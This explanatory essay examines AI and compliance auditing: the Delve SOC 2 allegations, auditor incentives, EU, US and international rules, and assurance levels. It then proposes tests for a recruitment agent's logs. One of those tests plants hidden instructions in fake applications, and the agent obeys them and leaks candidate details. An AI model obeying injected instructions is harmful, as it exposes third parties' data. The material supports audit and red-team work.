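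Delve denies the central claims. In an email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, its chief executive called the allegations "falsified claims" and wrote, "I personally assure you that you are in compliance". He acknowledged that human error had made public a document, which he said contained links to draft audit reports. Delve has also attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

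#### How strong the leaked evidence is

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on laptops and other devices in 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. This figure, the best known from the leak, is often overstated. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, for example, describes the 493 reports as near-identical. A shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud because honest firms reuse wording too, so Delve's explanation could account for it.

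Templates are a much less convincing explanation for the test results. DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports in the leak gave the same reasons for being unable to test the same four controls. According to each report, the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in key roles, and no customers who left. The fourth control required cyber insurance, but its result was about cyber incidents. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

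These statements describe what happened at each company, so they should differ. If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its review period, the chance that all 259 would lose none would be about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the chance for all 259 would be about 7%.

The main uncertainty is whether accountants replaced this text before signing. A draft may contain placeholder results, which a careful accountant would replace. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the template without doing so. The accountants' working papers would help settle this, because an accountant who tested 25 departing employees should still have their names, dates and login records. A court or a licensing board could demand those papers, but a customer reading the report usually can't.

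DeepDelver is also an anonymous, unhappy customer who says their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate. That is a reason to be cautious about DeepDelver's account of what happened at one client. It matters less for the counts, because DeepDelver published the files and anyone can repeat the search.

#### What happened next

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports Delve's exit from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, and WeMoral reports a class action. Inc. names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that announced moves to other platforms. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Investors and clients may leave a company to protect their own reputations, so their departures do not prove that the reports were false.

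Clients could still suffer if the allegations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications. A start-up that told a hospital it protected patient records would be responsible for that statement even if it believed its auditor.

DeepDelver's account also describes two checks that worked better than the audit. Many large customers never opened the report, but a few asked to see the penetration test behind it. The author's company had no test to show them and lost some of those deals. If the account is accurate, Delve's own free chatbot was also stricter than the auditor. When the author asked it about the ready-made evidence, it replied more than half the time that the evidence was insufficient.

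### What the accountants changed

The AICPA responded through peer review, in which accountants from one firm examine another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert the institute sent to reviewers in May, though it does not mention Delve. Under the alert, reviewers should find out how a firm uses outside platforms, whether it finishes its audits implausibly fast, and whether it adapts each audit to the client.

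If something looks wrong, the reviewer may select several SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, the audit firm has not followed professional standards, and the reviewer should class those audits as "nonconforming". That makes a bad peer review report more likely, and the firm may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its completed work.

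Comparing several reports improves on the old practice, in which a reviewer might have looked at just one SOC 2 file. The AICPA now says one file is often not enough. A report stating that no customers left during the period looks normal by itself, and the problem becomes obvious only when five unrelated companies have the same result in the same words.

The comparison would be easy to evade, though, because a language model can rewrite one set of invented results in five ways and vary the sample sizes. To catch that, a reviewer would have to repeat some of the tests using records from the client's own systems. Peer review has the same weakness as the audits, since accounting firms generally choose and pay their own reviewers. The AICPA's enhanced oversight programme partly remedies this by having a subject expert recheck selected reviews. By contrast, auditors of listed US companies face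 inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which they can't choose or replace.

The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. According to Umesh, a draft released in October would add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated decisions. In November, isaacobannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the institute was also seeking comments on its rules for how a vendor describes its system. Comments on the main criteria close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the revised criteria, they will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier.

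These additions would give auditors better questions to ask about AI agents. But if points of focus remain optional, a vendor could still get a clean report without a specific control against data poisoning, as long as its auditor thought it met the broader criterion. The reported changes also don't affect who picks or pays the auditor.

A separate AICPA project might change the incentives. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are developing a certification that *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes as an independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the AICPA expects a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If an insurer has to pay claims on the systems that pass, it will lose money on those that should have failed, which an ordinary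 auditor normally doesn't.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do for SOC 2.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly left about half under the existing system and made four changes for the rest:

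1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

The technicians also measured emissions at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

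A passing audit was almost no evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if all seven plants that failed were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A pass therefore raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, averaged over several pollutants. If the same reduction applied to particulates, the 52 false passes would fall to about 10, and a pass would raise a reader's confidence in compliance from 41% to 80%.

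The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems. These auditors could report accurately when their incentives changed, so incompetence alone does not explain the inaccurate reports under the old system.

Emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system compared with the others, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because they faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned their true emissions.

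More checking without a change in incentives seems to accomplish less. In a related experiment, published in 2018, the same researchers had the regulator inspect a random half of the plants about twice as often as usual, but average emissions hardly changed.

The main weakness of the audit experiment is that the researchers made all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The flat fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, and the higher pay alone could have made auditors work more carefully.

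### Why selection and rechecking need each other

A simple model suggests why the combination might work better than any one part. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

q × d × L > b

Here q is the chance that somebody rechecks the audit, d is the chance that a recheck exposes a false pass, L is what the auditor loses if exposed, and b is what the auditor gains from the false pass.

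Suppose a false pass keeps a client worth $4,000, exposure would cost the auditor $100,000, and a recheck exposes 80% of false passes. Honesty then pays if somebody rechecks more than 5% of audits. But suppose the auditor depends on a platform that sends it $600,000 of work a year and would stop if clients failed. Even if somebody rechecked every audit, the expected loss from a false pass would be only $80,000, so the penalty would have to be much larger to keep this auditor honest.

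Random assignment and a central pool nearly eliminate the part of b that comes from pleasing a client, because neither the client nor a platform can reward a lenient auditor with more work. Rare rechecks would then be enough to deter false passes made for that reason. But b also includes any money an auditor saves by staying at home and inventing the readings, so some rechecking remains necessary.

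Real auditors also care about their reputations, their licences and doing good work, and many would be honest however they were paid. The Gujarat results show only that these motives were too weak to keep audit reports honest in that market.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires outside audits of some AI systems but lets the company choose the auditor. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

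The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If the software recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US discrimination investigators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

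Under the city's strict definition of independence, the auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. As with SOC 2, an audit fee does not count as a financial interest.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found audit reports at 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates at 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

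The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer that finds no bias can publish the audit and look responsible, while one that finds a ratio of 0.5 has a reason to conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions and that it never needed an audit. Outsiders can't distinguish that second employer from one that doesn't use such software. So even if every auditor was honest, readers can infer little about hiring software in general from the high published ratios.

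The city could have investigated but rarely did. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three-quarters never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which suggests that the department's review was superficial.

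Complaints were unlikely to be a good way to catch missing or false audits. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved, much less that an audit is missing. Companies that received false passes in Gujarat had no reason to complain either, so the experiment sent technicians to randomly chosen plants.

### What changes when the auditor is testing an AI agent

The Gujarat results probably apply to AI auditors' incentives, since an auditor who wants to keep a client has the same reason to be lenient whether the client runs a factory or an AI system. It's less clear that the same remedy would work for AI audits.

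An agent is harder to recheck than a factory. A technician who returns to a factory measures the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but an agent may have a new model, new tools and a new policy file by the time a second auditor arrives. The first auditor would therefore have to keep a copy of the version tested and the attacks used. Agents can also respond differently to the same prompt. If one blocks 47 of 50 staged attacks for the first auditor and 44 for the second, the difference could easily be chance. An auditor should lose pay only for discrepancies too large for chance to explain, so rechecks would miss small exaggerations.

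Assigning auditors also requires someone with the power to impose them. Gujarat's plants had to accept the regulator's auditor because the law already required an audit. SOC 2 is voluntary, and a vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the scheme and buy a report elsewhere. A large customer or an insurer could refuse reports from outside the scheme, but a small customer lacks that leverage.

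Random assignment also works only if most of the auditors in the pool are competent. Many firms in Gujarat could take an air sample, but far fewer firms can tell whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in an email. A vendor that chooses its own auditor may therefore be looking for expertise rather than leniency. Randomly assigning auditors who have passed a practical test would preserve most of the benefit. The test could use agents with known faults, just as the British accessibility trial used web pages with known faults.

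The Gujarat plants cut their emissions because the regulator could punish them, sometimes by closing them. A vendor that receives an honest but unfavorable report on its agent may face no penalty if the framework is voluntary and its customers don't read the report. Honest auditing would still give careful customers better information, but the evidence from Gujarat gives little reason to expect safer agents unless somebody acts on the findings.

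## What AI rules accept today and what they could demand

Few AI companies are legally required to undergo an outside audit, whereas Gujarat's polluting plants were. Even under the EU's rules, which are the most detailed, most high-risk AI systems will need only a self-assessment.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have risk management, logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy, among other things. Before a company sells such a system, the system must undergo a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that it meets these requirements. For many systems the company does this itself, under a procedure called internal control. Others must be assessed by a *notified body*, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. The table follows *Article 43* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.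 The table's dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The company, if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards or common specifications, and otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and public benefits, policing, migration, courts | The company | 2 December 2027 |
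| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which is sometimes the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells an agent for rejecting job applicants will not need an outside assessment before the product goes on sale. Under internal control, a procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the product complies. Authorities can demand the documentation later.

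The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, no company has to do either kind of assessment. A system already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

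A coverage score would not satisfy internal control, because the company has to meet the Act's own requirements, not OWASP's or NIST's list. But the company could include the score in its technical documentation, and one of its own employees decides whether the evidence is good enough. Before a sale, the Act accepts the company's judgement, even if the company relied on the score.

That company may also struggle to find out what the score means. Suppliers of tools for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs to comply. The amended Act exempts suppliers that release their tools publicly under a free and open-source licence, and this exemption should cover Microsoft's toolkit.

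A notified body can investigate much more thoroughly. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the model itself only after other reasonable methods have failed. It also carries out periodic audits. The July amendments added a code for agentic AI to the list of technologies that a notified body can apply to assess.

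The company can usually choose its notified body, but it must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one. This stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the best result, but not from picking a lenient one. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The company doesn't choose the assessor but still pays it directly.

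The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other areas in the table's second row. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has stronger powers over companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate Europe-wide risks.

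Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand any access that an AI company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. It can make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn the test questions. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

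But the Commission does not have to use these powers, and a company whose own information seems adequate may never face an evaluation. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a routine outside check. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. One way to look, the code suggests, is a public call lasting 20 business days.

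The AI Office also supervises most of the AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. A company that gives it incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. National authorities normally still supervise an agent that a small firm builds on somebody else's model.

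### California, New York and Paris

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company could presumably disclose that none were. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

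New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Another California bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. The original version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to seek a lenient certifier, so the state would have to check the certifiers carefully.

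Most international commitments are weaker. In the November 2026 Paris Call, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that uses no outside evaluators could argue that it already complies. In a separate passage about safety standards, the signatories also commit to independent third-party evaluation, but only for standards that national authorities have set or recognised.

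The wording of the Paris declaration on AI was still changing as leaders signed it. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas needing immediate results. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds verification. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. Seven weeks before the declaration, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

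The table shows how much a 100% coverage score from a company's own software would count for under each of these rules.

| Rule | Is an outside check compulsory? | What the score would count for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | No | Supporting evidence at most |
| AI Act, notified body | Yes | A document that the assessor may test or disregard |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | Information that the Commission may find insufficient |
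| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for signatories' models with systemic risk | Nothing towards the outside evaluation |
| SB 53 | No | Optional material in a public report, with penalties if it is materially false |
| RAISE Act | No | Much the same, from 2027 |
| Paris Call | No | Nothing specific |

### What researchers want auditors to be able to do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each level indicates how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

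| Level | How the auditor works | Example of a conclusion | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries one system for a few weeks, and sees some documents and staff | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company may not do what its documents describe, or may be hiding something | $300,000–$600,000 |
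| 2, moderate | Spends months on logs, internal records and interviews, and repeats some of the company's tests | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems may exist in areas the auditor did not sample, or the company may be committing sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Has full access for years, with continuous monitoring | There were no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Someone may have compromised the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
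| 4, very high | Uses several teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | The company is obeying agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat | The company may have a method of evasion that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn had some features of level 2 but covered only one question.

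The levels would improve on a pass mark because a reader could see from them which failures the auditor could have missed. A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so a clean report at that level can't rule out deception.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor can be right about a component and wrong about the company. One cause is looking at the best-behaved product. An auditor might find that a company's customer service agent is well controlled without learning that an internal agent has access to the payroll. Another is that the system changes after the audit, so they want its conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, as in the profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose. (Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so some of them have an interest in more auditing.)

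*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why queries alone reveal too little. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies has to guess which prompts will make it fail. With access to the model's weights and internal calculations, the auditor can search for such prompts more efficiently and can retrain the model to find out what dangerous abilities its safety training has suppressed. Documents about how the company built and tested the model help the auditor decide where to look.

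Better access doesn't help if the auditor is beholden to the company or nobody acts on the findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, because much depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after the audit. It suggested a national incident reporting system to help auditors find problems, and a board to oversee the auditors.

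### Seven demands, applied to one log

Most of these proposals concern very large developers, but customers and regulators could apply the same principles to an ordinary company's compliance report. Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent that reads applications, emails candidates and books interviews. Its compliance software shows a green tick beside "Logging" and a coverage score of 100%.

The EU's logging requirement is fairly weak. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", which comes close to requiring only that logging exist. The system must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation, but the article does not require anyone to stage a misuse and check whether the log reveals it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system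 logs are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, a log could show that a recruiter approved a rejection but not whether the recruiter understood that the decision was theirs to make.

#### State which claim the report makes

The company should replace the tick with claims that evidence could disprove. It could state that the logging module was installed throughout November (presence), that the log recorded every action the agent took that month (operation), and that staff notice at least 90% of serious misuses within 30 minutes (effectiveness). If it has evidence only for the first claim, it should publish only that one.

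#### Use a fixed, public denominator

The company's software counted 50,000 actions in November and found all of them in the log, so it calculated 100% coverage. But it counted only actions that passed through the governance toolkit. The email, calendar and database services that the agent used counted 52,000. The other 2,000 were emails that the agent sent through an old marketing account. The log therefore covered 96% of the agent's actions.

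The company should publish its definition of an action and the list of services that will supply the counts before the month begins. If it later changes the definition, it should report the score under both versions for a while. The same rule would suit a framework score. If a company drops three inconvenient items from OWASP's list of ten and meets the other seven, it should have to report 7 out of 10 rather than 7 out of 7.

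#### Give the verifier the raw evidence

The verifier needs the log entries, the agent's permissions and the code that calculates the score. The email and calendar services should provide their counts directly. Someone who could only query the agent would receive an email from it without learning whether the log recorded that email.

This log contains applicants' names and perhaps their health or immigration details. The company could replace the names with codes and let the verifier look up a small sample of them on the company's premises. If the company refuses to hand over evidence and has no good reason, the verifier should count the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Financial auditors are already allowed to do this.

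#### Let the verifier choose the tests and plant failures

The verifier could submit fake applications, without telling the company which ones are fake, to make the agent send or book 300 things the verifier knows about. In this example, 288 of these actions appear in the log, and the 12 missing ones all went through the marketing account. If all 300 had appeared, the verifier could have been 95% confident that the log missed no more than about 1% of such actions.

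To test effectiveness, the verifier hides instructions in 40 of the fake applications, telling the agent to send other candidates' details to an outside address. The verifier controls the address, and the details are invented. Suppose the agent obeys all 40 times, and the company's staff notice 31 of the leaks within half an hour. That is 78%, with a plausible range from about 62% to 88%, so the company's claim of 90% looks wrong.

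The verifier should also test the compliance software by breaking the log on a copy of the system and checking whether the score falls. The verifier might stop the log for an hour, fill it with old entries, or delete the recipients' addresses. Software that only checks whether a module is installed might catch one fault out of 20. This test is cheap, and a vendor could run it once and publish the result for all its customers.

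The Commission's rule about switching off a company's recording software would be awkward to apply here, because the test checks the log itself. The verifier should leave the software running and conceal only which actions are planted.

#### Separate selection and payment from the company

As in the Gujarat experiment, somebody other than the company should choose and pay the verifier. Brundage and colleagues also want somebody else to pay at level 3 and above. For the recruitment agent, an accreditation board could randomly assign a verifier who has passed a practical test. The company would pay a standard fee to the board, which would pay the verifier whatever the result. A second verifier would repeat some of the tests for one company in ten.

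#### Publish the discrepancies

The public report should show the company's figures beside the verifier's. For this log, it would contain four lines and the company's explanation of any difference.

| Claim | Company's result | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| The logging module is installed | Yes | Yes |
| The log records every action | 100% | 96% |
| Staff notice serious misuse within 30 minutes | 90% | 78% (31 of 40) |
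| The score falls when the log is broken | Not tested | In 1 case out of 20 |

If many companies published such tables in a standard format, researchers could measure how far self-reported scores are usually off and which vendors' software produces the largest errors. The idea has some support, since the Paris signatories have agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format. The published tables should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the name of the marketing account, at least until the company has closed the gap.

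#### Attach liability to false scores

A senior official at the company should sign the claims. It would be hard to prove in court that "Grade: A" is false, since nobody knows exactly what it means. The claim that the log recorded every action in November could be proved false by showing that 2,000 actions are missing, so the demand for specific claims makes the signature requirement enforceable.

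A company that makes an honest mistake and corrects it quickly should face little or no penalty. A rule might waive the penalty for corrections made within 30 days of discovery, and impose a heavy one on a company that learns its score is wrong and leaves it posted for eleven months, as MORSECORP did. The vendor of the compliance software should also be liable if it described an installation check as proof that the log works.

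### The case against demanding all this

A small firm may not be able to afford an audit. The cheapest one that Brundage and colleagues describe costs about $300,000, which is 15% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million and 0.03% for one that takes in $1 billion. The test of the recruitment agent's log would be far cheaper, at $16,000 if it took a specialist eight days at $2,000 a day. But logging is only one control, and testing ten at that price would cost $160,000. Some firms would give up, and their customers might switch to a larger competitor whose product is no safer.

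There are also too few qualified people. Testing the logs of 10,000 companies once a year, at eight days each, would take more than 360 full-time people. The EU has already run into a similar difficulty, and has temporarily allowed notified bodies that assess other products, such as medical devices, to assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. If regulators demand more audits than competent people can do, they will probably get copied reports like those DeepDelver alleges.

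Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. An agent's instructions and tools may be most of what a start-up has to sell, and a verifier may later work for its competitors. Verifiers could examine such material on the company's premises, or use software that runs a test without revealing the material to either side. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far it has covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

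The security risk of outside access also grows when one verifier holds the action logs of 200 companies, so verifiers should copy as little as possible and delete their copies afterwards. Deletion makes rechecking harder, so each company would need to keep a sealed copy that it couldn't alter.

The verifiers could also become too close to the industry. The people who understand AI agents best often used to work, or hope to work, for the companies that make them. An accreditation board might set rules that suit its existing members and keep out cheaper or tougher rivals. Excluding everybody with ties to the industry would make the shortage worse, so it seems better to disclose the ties, impose a waiting period before people move between AI companies and verifiers, and have a separate body repeat some of the work. Nobody has tested this combination on AI auditors.

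These objections are persuasive against a full audit for every agent but much weaker against the first two demands. A company can state exactly what it claims and publish its denominator without hiring anyone or revealing secrets.

### Lighter checks for low-risk agents

A regulator could base the level of checking on what an agent can do. Company size is a poor guide, because a three-person firm can give an agent control of a client's bank account. The table lists three suggested tiers for the logging control.

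| What the agent can do | Who checks the log | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise internal documents | Its own software, with random outside spot checks | The exact claim, the denominator and the date |
| Email outsiders or change customer records | Its own software, using counts from the email and database services, with an outside review of the tests every year | The same, and the reviewer's corrections |
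| Make payments, or decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care | An assigned verifier who plants failures | The same, and a full table of discrepancies |

In the lowest risk tier, automated reports would remain the normal evidence. Suppose 10,000 companies have such agents and a regulator checks a random 1% of them each year. At $4,000 a check, this would cost $400,000 a year, or $40 per company. If 10 of the 100 reports checked were false, the regulator could estimate that between about 5% and 17% of all such reports were false, and decide whether to check more. It could also move a company caught with a false report up a tier for two years.

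The tiers would need careful definitions, because companies would have a reason to describe their agents as harmless. An agent that only summarises documents belongs in the lowest tier, but not if its login also lets it send email. Software can list every permission an agent has, using the records of the services that granted them. The company would have to report a new permission before the agent used it, and an agent that gained the power to make payments would move to the top tier that day.

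The EU already makes some requirements proportionate to company size. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and some can simplify parts of their quality management. Their systems must still provide the same protection. A similar form for agents could require a small firm to provide the three sentences about its log, the source of each count and the date of the last test, and allow it to write "not tested" where that is true.
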